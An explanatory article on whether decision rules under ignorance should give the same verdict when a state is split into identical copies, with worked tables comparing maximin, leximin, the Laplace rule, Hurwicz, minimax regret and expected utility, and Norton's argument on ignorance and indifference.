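# State duplication in decision rules: when splitting a state into identical copies changes the verdict

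## States, acts and duplicate states

In decision theory, state duplication means listing one possible state of the world as two or more states, with each available act having the same outcome in all of them. A grower deciding what to plant might list "a dry summer" once, or split it into a dry summer caused by El Niño and a dry summer with some other cause, though each crop would fare the same in both. Some decision rules give the same verdict on either list, but others can reverse their verdict because their calculations depend on the number of states listed. Decision theorists have disagreed since the early 1950s about whether a sound rule may do this, mainly for choices made without probabilities for the states.

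### The decision table

A decision table has a row for each act, that is, for each thing the chooser can do, and a column for each state. A state is one of a list of mutually exclusive, jointly exhaustive ways the world might be, which the chooser does not control. Where a row meets a column stands an outcome: what that act yields if that state is the true one. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, uses this example, with two acts and two states:

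| | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8 | 2 |
| o2 | 1 | 7 |

Gustafsson gives only the numbers, so for illustration let o1 be planting rice, o2 planting millet, S1 a wet summer and S2 a dry one. Rice does well in a wet summer and badly in a dry one, while millet does the opposite.

The numbers are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for the chooser. Luce and Raiffa (1957), in their textbook *Games and Decisions*, derive them from the chooser's preferences among the outcomes and among hypothetical lotteries with those outcomes as prizes. The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but averages are meaningful. An outcome worth 5, for example, is exactly as good as a fair coin toss between outcomes worth 8 and 2. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, thought it a bit odd to base a theory that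 does without probabilities on preferences among lotteries, and he developed part of his own account from a bare ordering of outcomes. An ordering is enough for a rule that only depends on which outcome is worse, but not for one that adds or averages utilities.

The definition of a state does not settle how finely to describe the world. A way of dividing all the possibilities into states is called a partition, and a problem usually has many. Luce and Raiffa give the example of an organism under observation. One observer lists two states, staying put and moving. Another splits moving into moving left and moving right, which gives three states. A third might add which leg moves first, or whether the animal raises its head. The states in each list are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, and Luce and Raiffa regard the two-state and three-state lists as equally good.

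### Given probabilities and ignorance

Luce and Raiffa borrow another example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, beside it. He can break the sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away, and the egg is either good or rotten. Suppose he knows that in such cases the sixth egg is rotten with probability 0.008. Breaking it into the bowl is then a lottery, with a 0.992 chance of a six-egg omelette and a 0.008 chance of no omelette and five wasted eggs. Choosing with known probabilities like these is usually called decision under risk.

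A city boy in the farmer's place has no idea what to expect of the sixth egg, which is speckled brown and looks unusually large to him, while the five in the bowl were white. He faces a decision under ignorance, which is a choice where the chooser has no probabilities for the states. Luce and Raiffa call this decision making under uncertainty, but Gustafsson considers that label unfortunate because it seems to cover the farmer's case too.

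A chooser may know less than this. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) sorts decision problems by the information they require. Problems with states and probabilities require the most, followed by problems in which the chooser can at least rank the states by plausibility, and then by problems with a bare list of states, which is ignorance in the sense used here. Problems with no states require the least, and in them each act comes only with a set of possible consequences. Duplicate states cannot arise in these problems, since a set does not contain the same member twice, but the chooser also cannot compare acts state by state. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than D, and that one act leads to A or C and another to B or D. If a list of states pairs A with B and C with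 D, the first act is better whichever state is true. Without the list, the chooser cannot make that argument, because nothing shows which consequence of one act is paired with which consequence of the other.

### Six rules for choosing

Here f(s) is the utility of act f in state s, and n is the number of states on the list. The rules below differ in how they use a row of these utilities.

| Rule | Definition | Formula |
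|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Ranks acts by their worst outcome. | min f(s); higher is better |
| Leximin | Applies maximin and breaks ties by the second-worst outcome, then the third-worst, and so on, counted state by state. | Put the utilities of each act in rising order, f₁ ≤ f₂ ≤ … ≤ fₙ; f beats g if fₖ > gₖ at the first place k where they differ |
| Expected utility with given probabilities | Ranks acts by probability-weighted average utility, the chooser having fixed the probabilities before listing the states. | Σ p(s) f(s); higher is better |
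| Laplace rule | Gives each listed state equal probability and then maximises expected utility. | (1/n) Σ f(s); higher is better |
| Hurwicz rule | Ranks acts by a fixed weighted average of their worst and best outcomes. | α min f(s) + (1 − α) max f(s), with α between 0 and 1; higher is better |
| Minimax regret | Picks the act whose largest shortfall from the best available act, state by state, is smallest. | max over s of [best available utility in s − f(s)]; lower is better |

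Sinn (1980) credits the worst-case rule, maximin, to Abraham Wald in 1945 and minimax regret to Jürg Niehans in 1948 and Savage in 1951. Wald's rule is often called "minimax" because statisticians tend to measure losses, and so minimise the maximum loss. Leximin agrees with maximin whenever the acts' worst outcomes differ. It ranks each act's outcomes in a list with one entry per state, so an outcome that occurs in two states appears twice.

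Expected utility with given probabilities and the Laplace rule use the same arithmetic but differ in where the probabilities come from. If the grower has a forecast that puts a dry summer at 60 per cent, the entries he makes for a dry summer must share that 60 per cent, however many there are. Under the Laplace rule he has no forecast and gives each of the n entries a probability of 1/n, so adding an entry changes every probability on the list. The rule rests on the principle of insufficient reason, also called the principle of indifference, under which events should count as equally probable when no evidence favours one over another. Luce and Raiffa trace the principle to Jacob Bernoulli, while Gustafsson credits a 1774 memoir by Pierre-Simon Laplace.

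Luce and Raiffa describe a way to find a chooser's α for the Hurwicz rule. The chooser compares an act that yields 0 in one state and 1 in the other with an act that yields x in both. The Hurwicz scores of these acts are 1 − α and x, so someone who is indifferent between them when x is 3/8 has an α of 5/8. An α of 1 turns the rule into maximin, and an α of 0 makes it rank acts by their best outcome. Luce and Raiffa use α as the weight on the worst outcome, as the table above does, whereas Maskin uses it as the weight on the best. The blog post *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) describes α in words as the weight on the worst case, but its formula puts that weight on the best.

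Suppose someone promises the grower ten extra units if the summer is dry, whatever he plants. The promise raises both entries in the dry-summer column by the same amount, so it seems to give him no reason to choose a different crop. Minimax regret is based on this idea. The bonus leaves every regret unchanged, because the best entry in the column rises with the rest, but it can change maximin's verdict by moving an act's worst outcome to another column.

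### Duplicates and refinements

A state s′ is a duplicate of a state s when f(s) = f(s′) for every available act f. In the table the two columns are then identical from top to bottom. Dividing Gustafsson's S2 into a dry summer with El Niño (S2′) and a dry summer without it (S2″) gives:

| | S1 | S2′ | S2″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| o2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

S2′ and S2″ exclude each other, as states must, and differ in some fact about the Pacific. They are duplicates only because that fact makes no difference to rice or millet. All six rules use only utilities, so they treat different outcomes of equal utility as the same.

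The definition covers only available acts, so whether two states are duplicates depends on the choice at hand. If the grower could also buy an insurance policy that pays only in El Niño years, the new row would have different entries under S2′ and S2″, and the two states would no longer be duplicates, although nothing about the weather had changed. Gustafsson considers a stricter standard, under which two states are duplicates only if every possible act, available or not, has the same outcome in both. Few pairs of states would meet that standard.

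Duplication invariance requires that adding or deleting a duplicate state leave the ranking of acts unchanged. Maximin meets this requirement, but the Laplace rule does not. When the states have probabilities, deleting a duplicate must mean merging it into the remaining copy, which takes on its probability, because striking out the column alone would lose that probability.

A refinement also splits a state, but into sub-states in which at least one act has different outcomes. Suppose that dry summers come in two kinds, dry throughout (S2a) and dry until August (S2b), and that rice yields 0 in one and 4 in the other:

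| | S1 | S2a | S2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| o2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The original entry of 2 for rice in a dry summer covered two different results. Splitting them changes the verdict under maximin, because rice's worst case was better than the alternative's, 2 against 1, and is now worse, 0 against 1. This doesn't violate duplication invariance, since S2a and S2b are not duplicates. The finer table includes a bad outcome that the coarser one left out, and a rule based on worst outcomes should respond to it. The same split can leave expected utility with given probabilities unchanged. If the two kinds of dry summer are equally likely, the average of 0 and 4 is the original 2, but under ignorance the grower had no basis for using that average.

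The literature sometimes blurs this difference. Maskin's formal condition permits removing a state only if some remaining state matches it for every act. But he explains the condition in words as "dividing a state into several substates should have no effect on the chosen decision". Taken literally, this also covers refinements, so maximin would violate it by changing its verdict on the rice. Whether the organism's moving left and moving right are duplicates or a refinement depends on whether the bet is on it moving at all or on where it goes.

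Maskin also discusses states in which all the acts have the same outcome. Such a state need not duplicate any other, and adding it can change the verdict of a rule that is unaffected by duplicates. For example, if the grower adds a state in which a flood ruins either crop, with a utility of 0 for both, the worst outcomes of rice and millet become equal and maximin no longer prefers either.

### History and names

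The requirement dates from attempts to define complete ignorance about the states. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz wrote a series of discussion papers for the Cowles Commission. According to a blog post, *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a paper from February set out the Hurwicz rule, and one from the end of the year derived a wider class of rules, those that depend only on the best and worst outcomes, from a few axioms. *Games Against Nature*, by the mathematician John Milnor, compared the main rules by the axioms they satisfy. It was issued as a RAND Corporation memorandum in 1951 and published in a book in 1954. In Luce and Raiffa's summary, one of the axioms is "column duplication", which says that adding a column identical to an existing one does not change the ordering of the acts. The blog post places Hurwicz's result before Milnor's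 paper. That is correct for the 1954 version, but the memorandum dates from the same year as Hurwicz's result, so it is unclear which of those came first. Hurwicz himself credited his axioms to an earlier Cowles paper by Herman Chernoff.

Luce and Raiffa included the requirement as their Axiom 11, on deleting a "repetitious" column. Hurwicz returned to it with Kenneth Arrow in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1972), published in a volume of essays for the economist G. L. S. Shackle. They formulated it as the deletion of repetitious states. In the introduction to the 1977 reprint, they stress that their approach, unlike the standard theory of subjective probability, does not presuppose a fixed list of states. A theory without a fixed list needs some condition to link its verdicts on different lists, and the deletion of repetitious states is one.

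Later authors gave the condition different names. Barberà and Jackson (1988), in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*, call it "independence of duplicate states", and Gustafsson calls it "State-Individuation Invariance". The blog post on Hurwicz uses "Coarse-Graining Invariance" because it treats removing a duplicate as merging two cells of a partition. Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, refer more broadly to invariance under modifications of the states of nature.

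Apart from Jaffray and Cohen's broader phrase, these names all refer to duplication invariance, though the formulations differ in what must stay fixed. Milnor and Gustafsson require the whole ranking of acts to stay the same after the split. Arrow and Hurwicz require only that the same acts remain optimal, and *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules, states their axiom in that form. The two versions are equivalent for a rule that ranks any two acts regardless of which other acts are available, because the optimality requirement can be applied to each pair separately.

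## Testing a decision rule with a duplicated state

One can test a rule for duplication invariance by ranking the acts in a decision table, copying one of the columns and ranking the acts again. If the ranking changes, the rule fails. The Laplace rule and leximin fail, though not always on the same tables. Maximin, the Hurwicz rule, minimax regret and expected utility with given probabilities pass on every table.

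### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Rank all the available acts with the rule, noting any ties.
2. Choose a state and write out its column a second time, with the same entry for every act. If the chooser has already fixed a probability for the state, the two copies share it.
3. Rank the acts again with the same rule.
4. Compare the two rankings from top to bottom, not just the acts in first place.

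The ranking has changed if a tie becomes a preference or the two worst acts swap places. The test also works in reverse, by deleting one of two identical columns from a table.

A rule violates duplication invariance if copying a column changes its ranking even once. An unchanged ranking is only weak evidence of invariance, because the tester may have chosen a column or table that doesn't reveal the violation. On the table for rice and millet, for example, the Laplace rule passes if the tester copies the wet summer, even though it fails if the tester copies the dry one. After a pass, the tester should try other columns, further copies and other tables. No number of passes proves that a rule is invariant, so a proof has to show from the rule's formula that an extra copy of a column cannot affect the result.

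### Six rules on one table

In Gustafsson's table, rice (o1) yields 8 in a wet summer and 2 in a dry one, while millet (o2) yields 1 and 7. The test splits the dry summer into two states with identical yields, one with El Niño and one without. The table below gives each rule's scores before and after the split. The Hurwicz scores use α = 1/2, and the expected utility scores use the grower's forecast that wet and dry summers are equally likely.

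| Rule | o1 and o2, two states | o1 and o2, dry summer doubled | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | o1, then o1 |
| Leximin | (2, 8) and (1, 7) | (2, 2, 8) and (1, 7, 7) | o1, then o1 |
| Expected utility with given probabilities | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 | o1, then o1 |
| Laplace rule | 5 and 4 | 4 and 5 | o1, then o2 |
| Hurwicz rule | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 | o1, then o1 |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 5 and 7 | 5 and 7 | o1, then o1 |

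Only the Laplace rule's verdict changes. With two states, each has probability 1/2, and the averages are (8 + 2)/2 = 5 for rice and (1 + 7)/2 = 4 for millet. With three states, each has probability 1/3, and the averages are (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4 for rice and (1 + 7 + 7)/3 = 5 for millet. If the grower had divided the wet summer instead, the averages would have been 6 for rice and 3 for millet, and rice would have stayed first.

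On the original table, the Hurwicz rule with an α of 1/2 gives the same scores as the Laplace rule, because the average of the best and worst of two outcomes is the average of both. With the extra column, the Laplace rule averages three numbers, while the Hurwicz rule still averages only the best and the worst. For any α, the Hurwicz rule scores rice at 8 − 6α and millet at 7 − 6α, so rice leads by 1 with or without the copy.

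Maximin and the Hurwicz rule pass the test for every table. Copying a column gives each act an outcome it already had, so the act's lowest and highest utilities cannot change. For each rule, Maskin gives a set of conditions that only that rule satisfies, and both sets include the deletion of repetitious states.

Checking minimax regret takes one more step, because an act's regret in a state depends on the best entry in that column. In a dry summer the best entry is millet's 7, so rice has a regret of 5 and millet a regret of 0. The copy has the same best entry and therefore the same regrets, so no act's largest regret changes. This argument works only if the two columns match for every available act. Congar and Merlin (2009), in *A Characterization of the Maximin Rule in the Context of Voting*, describe duplication as the "hallmark axiom" of the literature on complete ignorance, but their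 verbal statement of it mentions only the two alternatives under comparison. A match on those two is not enough for minimax regret, since a third act could be the best available in one column and not in the other.

We can also calculate how many copies it takes to change the Laplace rule's verdict. Suppose the list has k wet summers and m dry ones. The total for rice is 8k + 2m and the total for millet is k + 7m, so rice leads by 7k − 5m. Rice leads by 2 with one of each and by 4 with two of each, but trails by 1 with two wet summers and three dry ones. The verdict depends on the ratio of the two counts, and rice stays first as long as the list has fewer than 1.4 dry summers for each wet one.

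The same calculation works for any two acts. If each act is better than the other in at least one state, the tester can reverse the Laplace ranking by making enough copies of a state in which the lower-ranked act does better. The ranking is safe from reversal only when the higher-ranked act is at least as good in every state, because then there is no such state to copy.

### Economic scenarios and life on Mars

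*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* applies the test to a larger table, in which an investor chooses among the stocks of five companies under three economic scenarios. One stock, f5, yields 35, 20 and 23, which is never more than f1 and sometimes less, so the review discards it, leaving four acts. The investor then splits scenario 1 into two states, one with life on Mars and one without. The stocks pay the same in both, so the split duplicates the first column. The last two columns below extend the test by duplicating the other scenarios in turn.

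| Act | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Laplace average | Scenario 1 doubled | Scenario 2 doubled | Scenario 3 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | 28.3 | 30.5 | 27.5 | 27 |
| f2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | 40.3 | 42.5 | 47.75 | 30.75 |
| f3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | 33.7 | 26.25 | 49.25 | 25.5 |
| f4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 41 | 36.25 | 49.75 | 37 |

Before the split, f4 narrowly leads f2, with an average of 41 against 40.3. After it, f2 leads with (49 + 49 + 70 + 2)/4 = 42.5, and f4 drops to 36.25. The ranking changes because f2 does much better than f4 in scenario 1, 49 against 22, and the split counts that advantage twice. The review counts it against the Laplace rule that news about Mars could change an investment.

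Doubling scenario 2 or scenario 3 leaves f4 in first place, so a tester who checked only the best act would record a pass both times. But f3 overtakes f2 when scenario 2 is doubled, and f1 overtakes f3 when scenario 3 is doubled. If f4 were no longer for sale, the change caused by doubling scenario 2 would decide which stock the investor bought.

The other rules give different verdicts on this table, but splitting a state by whether there is life on Mars doesn't change any of them. Maximin ranks f1 first, because its worst outcome is 23. The Hurwicz rule with an α of 1/2 ranks f4 first, with a score of 49, and minimax regret ranks f2 first, with a largest regret of 26.

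The review also describes ordered weighted averages, a family of rules that includes maximin, the Hurwicz rule and the Laplace rule. These rules rank an act's utilities from best to worst and multiply each by a weight set by its rank. Maximin puts all the weight on the last place, the Hurwicz rule divides it between the first and the last, and the Laplace rule spreads it evenly. Duplicating a state makes the list longer but doesn't change the utility in first or last place, so the rules at risk of a changed verdict are those that put weight on the places in between.

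One of these is a rule by Yager, in which the chooser sets a degree of optimism between 0 and 1 and uses the most even (highest-entropy) weights compatible with it. With optimism at 0.7, the weights for three states are 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154, and f3 comes first with a score of 54.5, just ahead of f2 with 53.4. If scenario 1 appears twice, there are four states, and the weights become roughly 0.461, 0.276, 0.165 and 0.098. f2's score rises to about 54.1 and f3's falls to about 46.2, which puts f2 first. This rule therefore also fails the test, although its weights are far from equal.

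### Probabilities fixed in advance

Expected utility with given probabilities passes the test because the copies' probabilities add up to the original's. The grower's forecast gives a dry summer a probability of 1/2. After the split, the two entries for a dry summer share that 1/2, with 1/4 each if El Niño is as likely as not. Rice then has an expected utility of 8 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 5, and millet has 1 × 1/2 + 7 × 1/4 + 7 × 1/4 = 4, the same as before.

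The copies don't need equal probabilities. If El Niño accounted for only a fifth of dry summers, the probabilities would be 1/10 and 4/10, and the expected utilities would still be 5 and 4. In general, if a state has probability p and its copies have p′ and p″, then p′ + p″ = p. An act with utility u in the state has the same utility in both copies, so together they contribute p′u + p″u = pu. Every act keeps its expected utility, so the ranking cannot change.

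A tester could wrongly conclude that the rule fails if he copied the probability along with the column. The three states would then have a probability of 1/2 each. Rescaling them to sum to 1 would give each 1/3, and millet would come first. The tester's mistake would cause this result by making a dry summer twice as likely as a wet one, even though the forecast gave them equal probabilities.

The Laplace rule makes the same change by design, because it assigns equal probabilities afresh to the longer list. Millet has the higher expected utility whenever the probability of a dry summer is above 7/12, or about 0.58. The rule puts that probability at 1/2 when the list has two states and at 2/3 when the dry summer is entered twice, so its recommendation changes to millet although the grower has learned nothing about the weather. A grower who assigned equal probabilities to the original two states,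 and kept each state's total at 1/2 when he split one of them, would pass the test.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of expected utility in which the choice of partition makes no difference at all. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* gives the formula as

des(A) = Σ P(S | A) × des(A & S).

The desirability of an act A is an average of the desirability of doing A in each state S, weighted by the probability of S given that the chooser does A. Jeffrey made the probabilities conditional on the act because an act might influence which state comes about. All the states considered here are outside the chooser's control, so that possibility does not arise.

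Suppose S splits into S′ and S″. The desirability of doing A in S is itself an average over those two parts, so the single term for S equals the sum of the terms for S′ and S″:

P(S | A) × des(A & S) = P(S′ | A) × des(A & S′) + P(S″ | A) × des(A & S″).

This equation holds even when the act has different outcomes in the two parts, so the act's value stays the same under refinements as well as duplications.

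### Leximin and the number of worst outcomes

Leximin passed the test on the table for rice and millet, but that table could not have revealed its failure. The two crops have different worst outcomes, 2 and 1, so leximin never reaches its tie-break. To reveal the failure, a test must compare acts with equal worst outcomes.

In *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, Nehama (2016) describes Alice's choice between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. She would like to go with Bob but has no idea which concert he will choose. Hearing Bach with him is worth 2 to her, hearing Stravinsky with him is worth 1, and going to different concerts is worth 0.

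| | Bob chooses Stravinsky | Bob chooses Bach |
|---|---|---|
| a (Bach) | 0 | 2 |
| b (Stravinsky) | 1 | 0 |

The worst outcome is 0 for both acts. Leximin goes on to the second-worst, which is 2 for a and 1 for b, and so ranks a first. Nehama then supposes that, if Bob is a Stravinsky man, Alice doesn't know which of two football teams he supports. His team has no bearing on the value of the evening, so the new table has a duplicate of its first state:

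| | Stravinsky, first team | Stravinsky, second team | Bach |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (Bach) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| b (Stravinsky) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outcomes of a, from worst to best, are now 0, 0, 2, and those of b are 0, 1, 1. The worst outcomes still tie, but the second-worst is 0 for a and 1 for b, so b ranks above a. Under maximin, a and b tie in both tables because the rule compares only their worst outcomes, which are both 0.

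When worst outcomes tie, leximin favours the act with fewer of them. Here a has one 0 for each column in which Bob chooses Stravinsky, and b has one for each column in which he chooses Bach. Adding a single Stravinsky column to the first table therefore makes leximin choose b, and would do so even if hearing Bach with Bob were worth two million instead of 2. The Laplace rule responds less abruptly. On Alice's first table, a averages 1 and b averages 1/2. On the second, both average 2/3, so b would need a third Stravinsky column to come first.

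A smaller change makes both rules fail on another of Gustafsson's tables, where one act yields 2 and 1 in the two states and the other yields 1 and 2. Both rules initially rank the acts equally. When the second state is duplicated, the first act yields 2, 1, 1 and the second yields 1, 2, 2, and both rules rank the second act higher. Maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret still rank the acts equally.

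Maskin characterises leximin, which can fail duplication invariance, using a weaker version of that condition. The weaker version applies only to tables where no outcome of one act is as good as any outcome of another. The worst outcomes of two acts can never tie in such a table, so leximin and maximin agree on it, and duplicating a state doesn't change the verdict. The weaker version doesn't apply to Alice's table, because missing Bob is worth 0 whichever concert she attends.

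A rule can break ties without depending on the number of states. MINthenMAX, which Nehama proposes, ranks acts by their worst outcomes and breaks ties by their best. It ranks a first on both of Alice's tables because the worst outcomes are equal and a's best outcome is 2, while the other act's is 1. The rule depends only on each act's worst and best outcomes, so duplicating a state never changes its ranking on any table. Ben Larbi and colleagues define a rule that they also call leximin, but it compares the sets of consequences that the acts can have. These sets are {0, 2} and {0, 1} with or without the football teams, so a comes first both times.

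The test also applies to voting rules, with voters in place of states, and a rule that counts worst outcomes fails there too. In an example from Congar and Merlin, five voters rank five candidates. Four put candidate d last and one puts c last. The antiplurality rule ranks candidates by how few voters put them last, so c is above d. If four more voters join with the same ranking as the voter who put c last, c has five last places to d's four, and the order reverses. The voting version of maximin ranks candidates by the lowest position any voter gives them, so c and d are tied both before and after the new voters join.

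### Refinement and the worst state on the list

Maximin's verdict does not depend on how many times a state appears, but it can depend on how finely the list describes the world. Take two acts, x and y, and two equally likely states:

| | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | −4 |
| y | 0 | −5 |

Maximin ranks x first, since −4 is better than −5. Now suppose that T2 covers two equally likely sub-states, that x yields −1 in one and −7 in the other, and that y yields −5 in both:

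| | T1 | T2a | T2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | −1 | −7 |
| y | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The worst outcome of x is now −7, so maximin ranks y first. The first table showed only −4, the average of −1 and −7, so maximin could not take the −7 into account. Expected utility with given probabilities does not change. For x, it is 10 × 1/2 − 4 × 1/2 = 3 on the first table and 10 × 1/2 − 1 × 1/4 − 7 × 1/4 = 3 on the second. For y, it is −2.5 on both.

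Expected utility stays the same here only because −4 was the correct average. If x had yielded −1 and −9 in the two sub-states, the entry for T2 should have been −5, and the finer table would have corrected a mistake in the coarser one.

Adding a hundred copies of T2b would not change maximin's verdict, but removing T2b would put x back in first place, with a minimum of −1 against y's −5. T2b does not have to be likely to change the ranking. If it made up one part in a thousand of T2, the average for x in T2 would be about −1, and maximin would rank x first by a wide margin on the coarse table but still rank y first on the fine one. An average is never lower than the lowest number in it, so replacing an averaged entry with its parts can lower an act's maximin score but never raise it.

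Leximin reverses its ranking along with maximin in this example, because the worst outcomes do not tie. Under the Hurwicz rule, x is ahead on the coarse table at every α. On the fine table, x scores 10 − 17α and y scores −5α, so the ranking reverses only for a fairly pessimistic chooser, with α above 5/6. Under the Laplace rule and minimax regret, x is ahead on both tables.

The earlier split of the dry summer, in which rice yields either 0 or 4, shows that refinement can affect both of those rules. The Laplace averages become 4 for rice and 5 for millet, the same as when the dry summer merely appeared twice, because 0 and 4 have the same total as 2 and 2. The reversal therefore comes entirely from the extra column. Under minimax regret, the new outcomes raise the largest regret for rice from 5 to 7, which is also the largest for millet, so a preference for rice becomes a tie.

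It is therefore leximin, not maximin, that violates duplication invariance. The two are easy to confuse because leximin is short for "lexicographic maximin", the name Maskin uses. The table below shows how each rule responds to the two operations.

| Rule | Copying a state | Refining a state |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Never changes the ranking | Can change it, if an act has a new worst outcome |
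| Leximin | Can change it, if worst outcomes tie | Can change it |
| Expected utility with given probabilities | Never changes it | Never changes it, if each original entry was the probability-weighted average of the new ones |
| Laplace rule | Can change it, unless one act is at least as good as the other in every state | Can change it |
| Hurwicz rule | Never changes it | Can change it, if an act has a new worst or best outcome |
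| Minimax regret | Never changes it | Can change it, if an act has a new largest regret |

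## Deciding whether duplicates should make no difference

Copying a state can change how the Laplace rule and leximin rank options. That is a fault only if duplication invariance is a sound requirement. The case for it mostly starts from what it means to know nothing about which state is true. Critics answer that a chooser who knows the list of states already knows something, or that nobody is ever that ignorant.

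### What the length of a list can show

Arrow and Hurwicz offered their axioms as a possible characterisation of complete ignorance. Maskin separates the conditions that seem reasonable for any chooser, such as dominance, from those that express ignorance. The conditions that express ignorance are symmetry, which requires that relabelling the states make no difference, and duplication invariance and a weaker version of it. He thinks duplication invariance captures the idea of complete ignorance "more than any other property".

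Symmetry alone would not make duplicates irrelevant. The Laplace rule satisfies it, because an average doesn't depend on the names of the columns, even though duplicating a column can change that average. But if a grower has no idea which summer is coming, entering the dry one twice gives him no more reason to expect it.

This argument is convincing when the chooser could just as well have drawn up a different list. Filomeno notes in *Suspension of judgment, non-additivity, and additivity of possibilities* that Milnor similarly thought the axiom especially worth keeping where the possible states do not separate naturally into a finite number of alternatives. According to Filomeno, neither Milnor nor the economist Ken Binmore considers the axiom indispensable.

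Binmore's work also suggests that such ignorance might arise in large worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* takes up Savage's distinction between small worlds, where a chooser can always think through the possibilities before acting, and large worlds, where some possibilities can't be thought through until they arise. Binmore argues that Bayesian decision theory, which has the chooser assign probabilities and maximise expected utility, is valid only in small worlds. In a large world any list of states is provisional, so its length may reflect only how far the chooser has got in describing the possibilities.

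Still, an axiom that defines complete ignorance cannot show that a particular chooser is completely ignorant. Binmore warns that the axiomatic method keeps people from considering factors outside the formalism. One such factor here is how the chooser got the list of states.

### Irrelevant news

The Mars example in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* gives a different reason for the requirement. An investor who has split scenario 1 and follows the Laplace rule will switch from stock f2 to stock f4 after learning that there is no life on Mars, even though this news has nothing to do with the stocks.

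A defender of the rule could reply that the investor split only one scenario, although Mars either has life or doesn't in the other two as well. If he had split all three, every column would have appeared twice and every average would have stayed the same. The news would then have removed one column from each pair, leaving f4 in first place throughout. This reply is fair for Mars, but some questions arise in only one state. In Nehama's example, Alice knows which football team Bob supports if he prefers Bach, but not if he prefers Stravinsky, so she can split only the Stravinsky column.

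The switch would also disappear if the investor kept the probabilities from his four-column list after hearing the news, with 1/2 for scenario 1 and 1/4 for each of the others. He would then prefer f2 throughout.

A fact can also be evidence about the states without affecting the outcomes. If El Niño summers tend to be dry, a forecast of no El Niño makes a wet summer more likely. The grower may then have good reason to switch to rice, even though El Niño makes no difference to either crop in a dry summer. The argument from irrelevant news works only for facts that affect neither the outcomes nor the plausibility of the states.

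### What Alice can observe

Nehama calls his version of the requirement "independence of irrelevant information". He defends it by asking what a player could observe. Bob's football team makes no difference to what Alice gets from either concert. Even if she could see what both of her acts would have yielded, she could not tell whether the correct table had two columns or three. The choice leximin recommends therefore depends on something she could not observe, and Nehama considers such a rule ill-defined.

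The argument assumes that Alice knows nothing about the world except the possible outcomes of her acts. Suppose instead that her date is one of three brothers, two of whom love Stravinsky. The outcomes are the same as before, but the extra column now represents a person she knows about. Nehama accepts that a player who has information to base a belief on should use it, so his argument doesn't settle what Alice should do in this case.

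He also requires symmetry between the states, which he notes rules out expected utility with unequal probabilities. Duplication invariance rules out equal probabilities too, so a player who accepts both conditions cannot maximise expected utility while she is ignorant.

### Ignorance without probabilities

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, reaches a similar conclusion about belief. He argues that a probability distribution can't represent complete ignorance, and uses an example from John Maynard Keynes. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. The principle of indifference gives each country a probability of 1/3. But if we merge Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles, the principle gives France 1/2. Norton keeps the principle, which is usually blamed for this inconsistency, and gives up the assumption that degrees of belief have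 to be probabilities.

Stated without numbers, the principle requires only equal belief, not equal probability. On the longer list, France, Ireland and Great Britain all get the same degree of belief, I. On the shorter list, France and the British Isles must also get equal degrees of belief. France already has I, so the British Isles get I too, the same as Ireland alone. A disjunction such as "Ireland or Great Britain" can therefore have the same degree of belief as each of its parts.

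Probabilities cannot behave in this way. If the value I were a probability, adding the probabilities for Ireland and Great Britain would give I + I = I, which holds only if I = 0. The probabilities of the three countries would then sum to 0 instead of 1. For a state of complete ignorance, Norton assigns I, which is not a number, to every proposition that is neither certain nor impossible.

Norton concedes that this derivation is not fully secure. A list of three differs from a list of two, so someone might hold that indifference applies to only one of them. He finds this far-fetched, and asks whether the paradox would return for someone who didn't know which list was special. But he also gives a proof in which the two descriptions differ only in their labels.

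In one thought experiment, we are waiting for a coded message about land and sea. Two code books assign numbers to the 16 logically distinct propositions formed from "land" and "sea", and a number that stands for a proposition in one book stands for its negation in the other. We expect the first book, then learn that the sender is using the second. Code 6, which we took to mean "sea", now means "not sea". If we are completely ignorant, this shouldn't change our confidence in the message, so "sea" and "not sea" get equal belief. By the same reasoning, "sea but not land" and its negation, "land or not sea", get equal belief.

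Norton adds only that a proposition never deserves more belief than one it implies. Writing b for degree of belief, this gives

b(sea but not land) ≤ b(sea) = b(not sea) ≤ b(land or not sea) = b(sea but not land).

The first and last terms are the same, so all four propositions get equal belief. Yet "sea but not land" is only one of the four combinations of land and sea, while "land or not sea" covers the other three.

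Norton shows that equal probabilities fail for symmetric descriptions too. Suppose a glass contains water and wine, and we know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water is then in the same range. If we spread probability evenly over the first ratio, the chance that there is more water than wine is 2/3, but if we spread it evenly over the second, the chance is 1/3. Neither ratio has a feature that the other lacks, so we cannot say that indifference applies to just one.

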